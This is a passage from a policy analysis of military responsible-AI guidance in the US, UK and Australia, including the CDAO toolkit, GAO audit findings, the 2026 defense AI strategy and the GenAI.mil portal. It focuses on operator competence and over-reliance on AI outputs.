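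The third tool is a Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan, which the contractor writes for larger programs above a certain level of ethical risk. It is the most useful of the three for operators. The contractor must identify points during design at which to test whether the equipment, the skills it requires, the training and the expected human performance fit together. For example, a test with a mock-up might show that the convoy planner needs an experienced logistics officer when the brigade intends to give it to new lieutenants. The contractor must also explain how the training requirements for operators follow from the analysis of the system. But the contractor only has to describe these methods, without meeting any required result, and the template is a draft that has not been approved for official use.

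An appendix compares the paper's topics with other organizations' principles. Under one from the engineering association IEEE, creators of AI systems "shall specify" the knowledge and skill needed for safe operation, and operators shall adhere to it. This would have made a good seventh checklist item, because it gives both the developer and the operator a duty and lets the people who know the system set the numbers.

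Government researchers and the Australian National University later tried out the method in the Defence Science and Technology Group's *Case Study*, applying it to an envisioned system for tactical command and control. An exercise like this can test whether the questions make sense, but not whether the answers help officers who use a finished system.

### Australia's 2026 policy

Official policy followed in March 2026, according to Cyber Daily's *ADF outlines its AI responsibilities as it weighs up benefits* (2026). The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) applies to the department, the armed forces and the Australian Submarine Agency. Its list of related documents does not include the 2021 method.

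The policy requires an identifiable official, the Accountable Officer, to answer for an AI system at each stage of its life. Delegating a task doesn't reduce this accountability. Before handing the system over, the officer must document its risks, limitations and controls, and communicate them to the next Accountable Officer. This would partly solve a problem with the American toolkit, where engineers may know that a planner handles snow badly and never tell the brigade. But the policy's examples of Accountable Officers are capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities, so the warning could still fail to reach the officer choosing the road, who is a level or two below them.

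Accountable Officers must also choose a "control model", which describes how a user and the AI interact and how people exercise control. They must make sure users are trained and supported "commensurate with the risk", but the policy doesn't set the content of the training or a pass mark. It also doesn't mention automation bias or over-reliance, both of which the report on the 2019 workshop covers.

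### How the documents compare

The table applies the three tests of competence, reliance and the human decision. As before, "specified" means that a document states what the person must do, how well they must do it, and who is answerable. "Asked" means that the document raises the matter but leaves out at least one of these, even if it makes the duty compulsory.

| Document | Competence | Reliance | Human decision |
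|---|---|---|---|
| JSP 936, Part 1 | Asked: training and supervision until staff are competent (paragraph 185) | Asked: training to calibrate trust (129–130) and other sources of information (42) | Asked: where people are involved and who is accountable (58) |
| Devitt and colleagues | Asked: how training requirements follow from system analysis (program plan, 6.2.9.1) | Asked: checklist item C, through its footnote to the topics in 3.2.4 and 3.2.5 | Asked: how the AI integrates with operators (item C; program plan, 6.2.2.1) |
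| Australian policy of 2026 | Asked: training "commensurate with the risk" (page 9) | Not mentioned | Asked: an Accountable Officer (page 7) and a control model (page 9) |

None of the nine entries is "specified". The British supervision rule comes closest because it sets out what happens to people who are not yet competent, but nobody can apply it consistently without a definition of competence. The entries nearly always omit how well an operator must perform, perhaps because each document covers so many kinds of system, which would support the innocent explanation.

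The documents also have common influences, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The Australian document compares its approach with the American principles, and the UK Ministry of Defence describes its own principles as closely aligned with NATO's. NATO guidance might eventually provide another comparison. In 2024 the alliance's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI, and the CDAO had made a NATO version of its toolkit. It is unconfirmed whether the board has finished the standard, or what the standard and the NATO toolkit require of operators.

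Legal force explains some of the differences. The American toolkit is voluntary, while the British directive and the 2026 Australian policy bind the staff they cover, creating duties to train people and make somebody answerable. But binding documents aren't necessarily more detailed. In Australia, the long discussion of reliance is in a non-binding workshop report, and the official policy leaves the subject out. In Britain, the basic rule on training is a "must", while the advice on calibrating trust is mostly a "should". Officials may hesitate to require something they don't yet know how to measure, whereas workshop participants can raise a problem without having to solve it.

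A document's audience matters at least as much. The Ministry can order supervision for a staff officer because it employs both her and her supervisor. The Australian program plan is for contractors, who can design training but can't make a brigade attend it, and the 2026 policy is mainly for officials who manage systems and hand them on. Guidance on responsible AI can therefore cover operators in more detail, at least on duties and named officials. It can also require thresholds despite the variety of systems, since the British directive already makes every project write its own acceptance criteria for human factors. The Ministry could require at least one of those criteria to measure how often operators catch the system's errors.

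## Whether anyone is obliged to use the documents

The Ministry of Defence requires British projects to follow JSP 936, but the CDAO's toolkit is voluntary for American projects. The US Department of Defense says the toolkit "does not, in itself, possess any legal or policy authority". Its gates are not binding either. If the convoy planner's team leaves one unsettled, the CDAO recommends that the project not move on, but the team can move on anyway. The website's home page, DoD's *Reliable Artificial Intelligence (RAI) Toolkit*, describes the toolkit as a self-assessment tool, so the people who answer the questions also judge the answers.

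### What is compulsory

Some related reviews are compulsory, including the senior review of autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09 and the authorization that software needs to run on military networks. A team could prepare for either without using the toolkit. But it can reuse its toolkit answers in those reviews, which is probably the best reason for a busy program manager to write them.

Saving work later is a better reason to answer some items than others. Officials who authorize software for a network want to know about its security, so a team that has already answered the security items has less to do at that stage. The same officials are unlikely to ask how many bad routes the staff officer catches, so measuring this does not save the team work in the same way.

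The DIU Guidelines are more binding, but only within DIU's own programs. The questions are compulsory there, and DIU has some power to insist on answers because it awards the contracts. A brigade that buys its planning tool through another office does not have to complete a DIU worksheet. It is unconfirmed what DIU does when a vendor refuses to answer.

There are decent reasons to keep the toolkit voluntary. The CDAO has kept revising it, and requiring teams to complete an unfinished form would mostly produce paperwork. Teams that must submit their answers to a superior may also leave out the most embarrassing risks, much as one of DIU's vendors was reluctant to describe its checks for bias.

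The problem with voluntary use is that teams will look for the items on human error if they already worry about tired officers, but have no reason to if they have never thought about them. Self-selection also makes it hard to tell whether the toolkit works, because careful teams are more likely to use it, and their projects would probably turn out better than the rest even if the questions had no effect.

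### Evidence of use

The public evidence that the DIU Guidelines have been used includes the two case studies of 2021 and the trial with eleven companies in 2022. The number of projects that have completed the CDAO's assessment is unconfirmed. An earlier version of the web application did not save answers, but by September 2025 the home page recommended that teams create accounts to save their projects and track their progress, so the CDAO may now be able to find out how many have finished.

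Even a count of accounts would be hard to interpret, because the Department also encourages people to use the toolkit for teaching or to work through imaginary projects, and the total would not separate those sessions from real ones. Other teams take a single tool from the tools list and never open the assessment.

The GAO report of October 14, 2026 offers some indirect evidence. The auditors surveyed ten parts of the Department, including all its armed services, and asked each about one use of AI. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), the survey ran from June 12 to August 14, 2025. Both versions of the toolkit had been out for at least six months by then. The table pairs each answer that EconoTimes reported with the nearest step in the toolkit.

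| Subject | Answers about the ten uses | Nearest step in the toolkit |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements that match the Department's six tenets | Four had none | Finding the relevant policies at intake |
| Operational risks | Six offices had identified some, four had not | Risk assessment during ideation |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven expected it, three did not know | Monitoring in the use stage |
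| Oversight bodies | Nine had set them up in guidance or begun to | None; this is a task for the organization |

The second row is the most informative, because a team that had finished the toolkit's risk assessment would normally have at least one operational risk to report. The four offices that had identified none had probably not finished the assessment, though some may have been at an early stage or left the work to another office. They are also unlikely to have recorded operator error, which is an operational risk.

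More of the ten cases had an oversight body than had identified risks, perhaps because an organization can set up a committee without knowing much about a particular system. A committee helps the staff officer only if it eventually asks about her. Ten cases are too few to estimate a percentage for the whole Department, and the GAO warned against generalizing from them.

Some offices may have wanted to use the tools and been unable to. A Marine Corps respondent told the auditors that responsible-AI tools were not available in the classified environment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). It is unclear whether the respondent meant the toolkit itself, but a team can't enter secret details of a targeting system on an ordinary website. An Air Force respondent reported that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics.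 That limits what any team can tell its operators.

### The office behind the toolkit

A voluntary document depends on people who promote it, answer questions and collect complaints. The CDAO had authority to fill ten responsible-AI positions, including one for an AI ethicist, but Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that only three were filled as of February 2026. There were 378 reported uses of AI that month, or 126 for each filled position. CDAO officials thought that the true number was higher and that the office was unlikely to fill the vacancies during its restructuring.

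The services carry out most of the Department's responsible-AI policy themselves, so they need a forum for sharing their practices. The Responsible AI Working Council was that forum, but it did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials from four components said they had problems during the gap that collaboration could have helped with. Bot Mutiny reports that the Joint Staff, for example, had trouble coordinating its work on the 2022 strategy, and that the Air Force had difficulty learning about other components' practices while it built its own oversight structure.

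CDAO officials blamed the gap in meetings on other priorities, including work on the generative AI toolkit. That work explains only part of the gap, because the CDAO released the toolkit in December 2024, although it still had to add the contents to the web application. If the officials are right, the CDAO stopped the meetings partly to write a second version of the toolkit, even though the services could have used them to describe how the first version worked in practice.

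The Department was also behind in carrying out the strategy. CDAO records from April 2026 showed 29 of its 64 lines of effort (45 percent) unfinished, nearly four years after it was published. An earlier audit by the Department's inspector general (DoD OIG) had found similar delays, reporting in November 2024 that the CDAO was overdue in producing both an AI policy and an implementation plan for the Department's AI adoption strategy. As a result, other organizations lacked a clear account of the CDAO's role, and the lack of a policy caused confusion between the CDAO and the Department's chief information officer. The delays may be one reason the toolkit had no policy authority, since a binding policy would have been the obvious place to require its use.

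GAO recommended in October 2026 that the CDAO give the council a charter and address its staff shortage. The Department agreed to both by email. GAO also suggested that Congress consider directing the Department to carry out earlier recommendations on related AI problems. One of these, from 2023, was to set a timeline for defining and identifying the Department's AI workforce. GAO still listed it as open in September 2025. The Department had planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026, but said it needed more money to finish.

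These measures would help the staff officer mainly through other people. A council that meets regularly could pass the Army's lessons about route planners to the Marine Corps, and a full office could help teams that get stuck. Neither recommendation would make the toolkit compulsory or set a standard for operators. Even a finished definition of the AI workforce might leave her out, because her job is planning convoys and AI is only a tool she uses for it.

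### New names and missing questions

By September 2025 the product's name on the website's home page had changed to the "Reliable" AI Toolkit, which kept the abbreviation RAI, but Johnson still used "Responsible AI" in slides from the same month. The CDAO's reason for choosing the new word is unconfirmed.

Both words come from the five ethical principles, but "Responsible" is the one about personnel, so the new title described the machine instead of the people. A title doesn't change the assessment's questions, though, and the home page still referred to the ethical principles. The later name, AI Assurance Toolkit, is more neutral, since a team could in theory seek assurance about operators as well as software.

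Differences between two online versions of the questions, both from the US Department of Defense, matter more. In the integration and deployment stage, the longer version includes a question about what protections exist for whistleblowers. It also instructs teams to create processes, where appropriate, for people harmed by the system to seek "remedy or redress". The web application version has neither, but it still has teams set up a portal for flagging concerns, a process for reporting incidents, and a procedure for finding the root cause of failures.

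Neither version is dated. The shorter one looks like an edited copy of the longer one, because it also omits the labels that link each heading to a SHIELD activity, but it is unconfirmed which came first. It is also unconfirmed whether the two passages were removed for policy reasons or just to shorten the form.

The whistleblower question matters to operators because they are often the first to see a system fail. Suppose the staff officer reports that the planner keeps choosing flooded roads, and her superior, who has promised a general that the planner will be in daily use by spring, tells her to stop complaining. A portal gives her a place to send the report but doesn't protect her career if she sends it. An officer who expects to be punished may keep quiet and check the roads herself. The engineers would then see few complaints and conclude that the planner worked.

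Leaving out redress affects other people more, such as a truck driver injured on one of those roads. Military personnel may have legal protections or claims independent of the toolkit. The longer version would have required the project team to find out about these protections and claims and tell people about them.

Both versions contain the same three items on user training and the same instruction to set up auditing or oversight of operational users. The instruction is useful because it includes operators in what needs checking. If someone shortened the list, they left its treatment of operators mostly intact.

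The same can't be assumed of the Rapid Deployment Toolkit, the short version that Johnson presented in September 2025. It is unconfirmed whether this version keeps the items on user training, but it drops them if it shows only the gates of the generative AI version. A team fielding a system in a hurry would be the most likely to use the short version and would have the least time to train anyone.

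### The January 2026 strategy

In January 2026 the Secretary of Defense issued a new AI strategy that changed the meaning of "responsible AI". According to the GAO, the strategy "clarified" that responsible AI involves using models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". A usage policy lists what a company's customers may not do with its model. The strategy also made objectivity a primary criterion for buying models.

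Until then, responsible AI had mostly concerned how the Department checked and restrained its own systems. The term now also includes a demand that suppliers not restrain the Department. The older meaning is still in use, since the GAO defined responsible AI in October 2026 as the approach that puts the five ethical principles into practice. But the strategy directed the CDAO to align existing AI policy with it, so further changes may follow.

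The main reason the Department gave was speed. The strategy called for a "wartime footing" and an "AI first" fighting force, and set new timelines for development. An unnamed official told Vincent (2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*) that the Department wants to deploy capabilities faster than its adversaries can adapt. The Pentagon's top AI officer rejected calls to slow AI development as "unilateral disarmament" (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

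Speed was already an aim of the 2022 strategy, which presented responsible AI as a way to overcome hesitancy and so hasten adoption. Johnson's 2025 slides carried the motto "Build Trust, Drive Adoption, Field First". In 2022 the obstacle was the doubts of the people who would use AI, which training and testing could reduce, while in 2026 the obstacles included companies' terms of use.

In a dispute with the Department, the AI company Anthropic sought contract terms to stop it from using the company's models for mass surveillance of Americans or in connection with lethal autonomous weapons. The Department insisted on being free to use any model it bought for purposes its leaders considered lawful. It later designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and ordered personnel to remove the company's products from national security systems. In August 2026 a federal district judge ruled these actions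 illegal, as Vincent reported, and litigation over the designation continued in October.

The Department's position has some merit. Congress and the courts set limits on what the armed forces may do, and it would be odd for a company's lawyers to do so in their place. An officer who has planned a night's work around a model also needs to know that it won't refuse a lawful request halfway through.

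But a usage policy can also guard against over-reliance. If a company forbids using its chatbot to rank targets, and the chatbot refuses to do it, a tired officer cannot accept a bad ranking from it. Without the policy, preventing that mistake depends on the law, the chain of command and the officer. The officer's competence therefore matters more than before, but the strategy's redefinition of responsible AI, as the GAO summarizes it, adds nothing about competence.

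The strategy does direct the Department to measure the effect of new AI capabilities on the mission. This could help operators if the convoy planner were judged by the share of convoys that arrive safely, which depends on the officer as well as the software. A measure such as hours saved would favor an officer who approves every route at a glance.

### GenAI.mil and tasks that operators choose

The checklists are least suited to the Department's largest AI deployment, GenAI.mil, a portal that gives service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial language models. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and the Department added versions of ChatGPT and Grok on August 31, 2026. Harper (2026) reports in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* that all the armed services under the Department have adopted it as their preferred system of this kind.

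Use of GenAI.mil has grown very fast. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, said in September 2026 that about 80,000 people in the Department had been using generative AI when the current administration took office. He said 1.7 million of its 3 million personnel had now used GenAI.mil, and about half a million seemed to use it almost every day. Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, had given a figure of 1.5 million in June. Two days after Mazol spoke, Graham reported more than 2 million users in a single week. That is more than Mazol's total for everyone who had ever used the portal, so the two figures can't cover the same group of people, but either would make GenAI.mil many times larger than any system with one defined task.

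It is unconfirmed whether users must complete training before they log on, or what rules apply to all of them. Some must follow their own organization's rules, such as the Marine Corps instruction to distrust and verify every output. The Department has published one check that the models passed, the Impact Level 5 clearance of ChatGPT and Grok, which lets the portal handle sensitive but unclassified data. That clearance concerns how securely the environment stores and processes data, so it does not prevent users from believing false answers.

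The toolkit assumes that a team decides at intake what a system is for. Nearly everything afterward depends on that decision, including the requirements, the risks and the tests. On GenAI.mil the user decides, often several times a day. The staff officer might use the same software to fill in a travel form, summarize patrol reports and ask which road the convoy should take that night. The worst outcome of these uses ranges from a delayed hotel refund to the deaths of the convoy's drivers.

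The next table shows how some of the toolkit's steps would change. The answers are fictional.

| Step | A convoy planner | A general chatbot portal |
|---|---|---|
| Define the use | "Rank roads for supply convoys." | "Help staff with their work." |
| Check the data | Compare the maps with the brigade's area | Impossible in advance, because users supply the documents |
| Score the risks | One score for an officer approving a blocked road | A different score for every task |
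| Test operators | Plant ten blocked roads | Plant errors in which task? |
| Decide on human involvement | An officer approves every route | Each user decides whether to check |

A portal team could truthfully give all the answers in the last column. It could do useful work on faults that turn up in many tasks, such as invented sources, and write a general course about them. But it could not write the officer's instructions for choosing a road, because it wouldn't know she was using the portal for that. The officer also decides for herself whether generative AI suits the task, and she may never have heard of the toolkit's prescreening guide.

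For example, Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary in the Department, said in April 2026 that he had told a short-staffed team with a report to write for Congress to "use GenAI.mil, do the best you can". A week later the team called the result the best report it had written in five years, according to ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*. The appeal of using AI for this work is easy to understand, since Congress required more than 1,400 reports from the Department in 2020, up from just over 500 in 2000.

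The report may well have been good, but the people who judged it were the ones who had been short of time to write it, and the account doesn't give the number of statements they checked. A project team building a dedicated report writer could have used the toolkit to decide in advance which figures someone must verify. Glassman's team had no project to assess, because it got its report writer as soon as he gave the instruction.

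Users can also build agents, programs that use a model to carry out a series of steps on their own. An official said earlier in 2026 that the workforce had made 100,000 of them with GenAI.mil. If the staff officer makes one that reads the patrol reports every morning and emails a list of roads to the drivers, she is its developer, program manager and operator. The Department's guide to the toolkit covers teams of one and advises them to work thoroughly through all the steps and roles.

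Few people will complete an assessment for an agent that handles a morning email. If each maker spent five minutes on each of the 115 items in the generative AI version, an assessment would take about 9.6 hours per agent, or roughly 480 working years for all 100,000 (at 2,000 hours a year). If the three people in the responsible-AI office then spent ten minutes reading each assessment, they would need almost three years. Most of this effort would be wasted, since many of the agents presumably do harmless tasks such as sorting mail.

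The count of 378 uses has a related weakness. The GAO describes a use case as a specific scenario in which the Department employs AI, so the officer's road list and her travel form are separate uses, and the Department would have far more than 378. An inventory that records the whole portal as one entry can't show which users are choosing roads with it.

It would be better for a portal to sort tasks by what happens if the output is wrong, and set rules for each task. The officer could fill in her travel form without any special check. Before using a summary of patrol reports to plan a convoy, she would have to read the reports for the chosen road herself. She could not let an agent send routes to drivers until an officer from another section had tested it on days with known blockages. These rules are short enough to appear on the screen, and her commander could enforce them without understanding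 language models.

The method relies on her to put the task in the right category, and people in a hurry tend to choose the easiest one. A summary may also start as background reading and become the basis for a decision an hour later. The portal could catch some of these cases by checking for words like "convoy" or "route" and reminding her of the rule, but it would miss others and annoy many people who were just writing newsletters. Spot checks by the brigade would catch a few more.

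The Department has started to think about matching models to tasks, but for a different reason. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, said in September 2026 that it needs to be more deliberate about making sure its models are "fit for purpose", because computing capacity is scarce and large models are expensive to run. He also said the Department was looking at how to change the way it integrates agents and how to map the workflows they take part in. A map drawn up to save computing power would also show where an officer depends on an agent's output and whether anybody checks it.

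The need for such a record will grow as the Department offers the same kind of models on its secret and top-secret networks, which Mazol said it plans to do. Users there will be more likely to choose tasks such as planning attacks, and the Marine Corps respondent to the GAO's survey said responsible-AI tools were not available on those networks.
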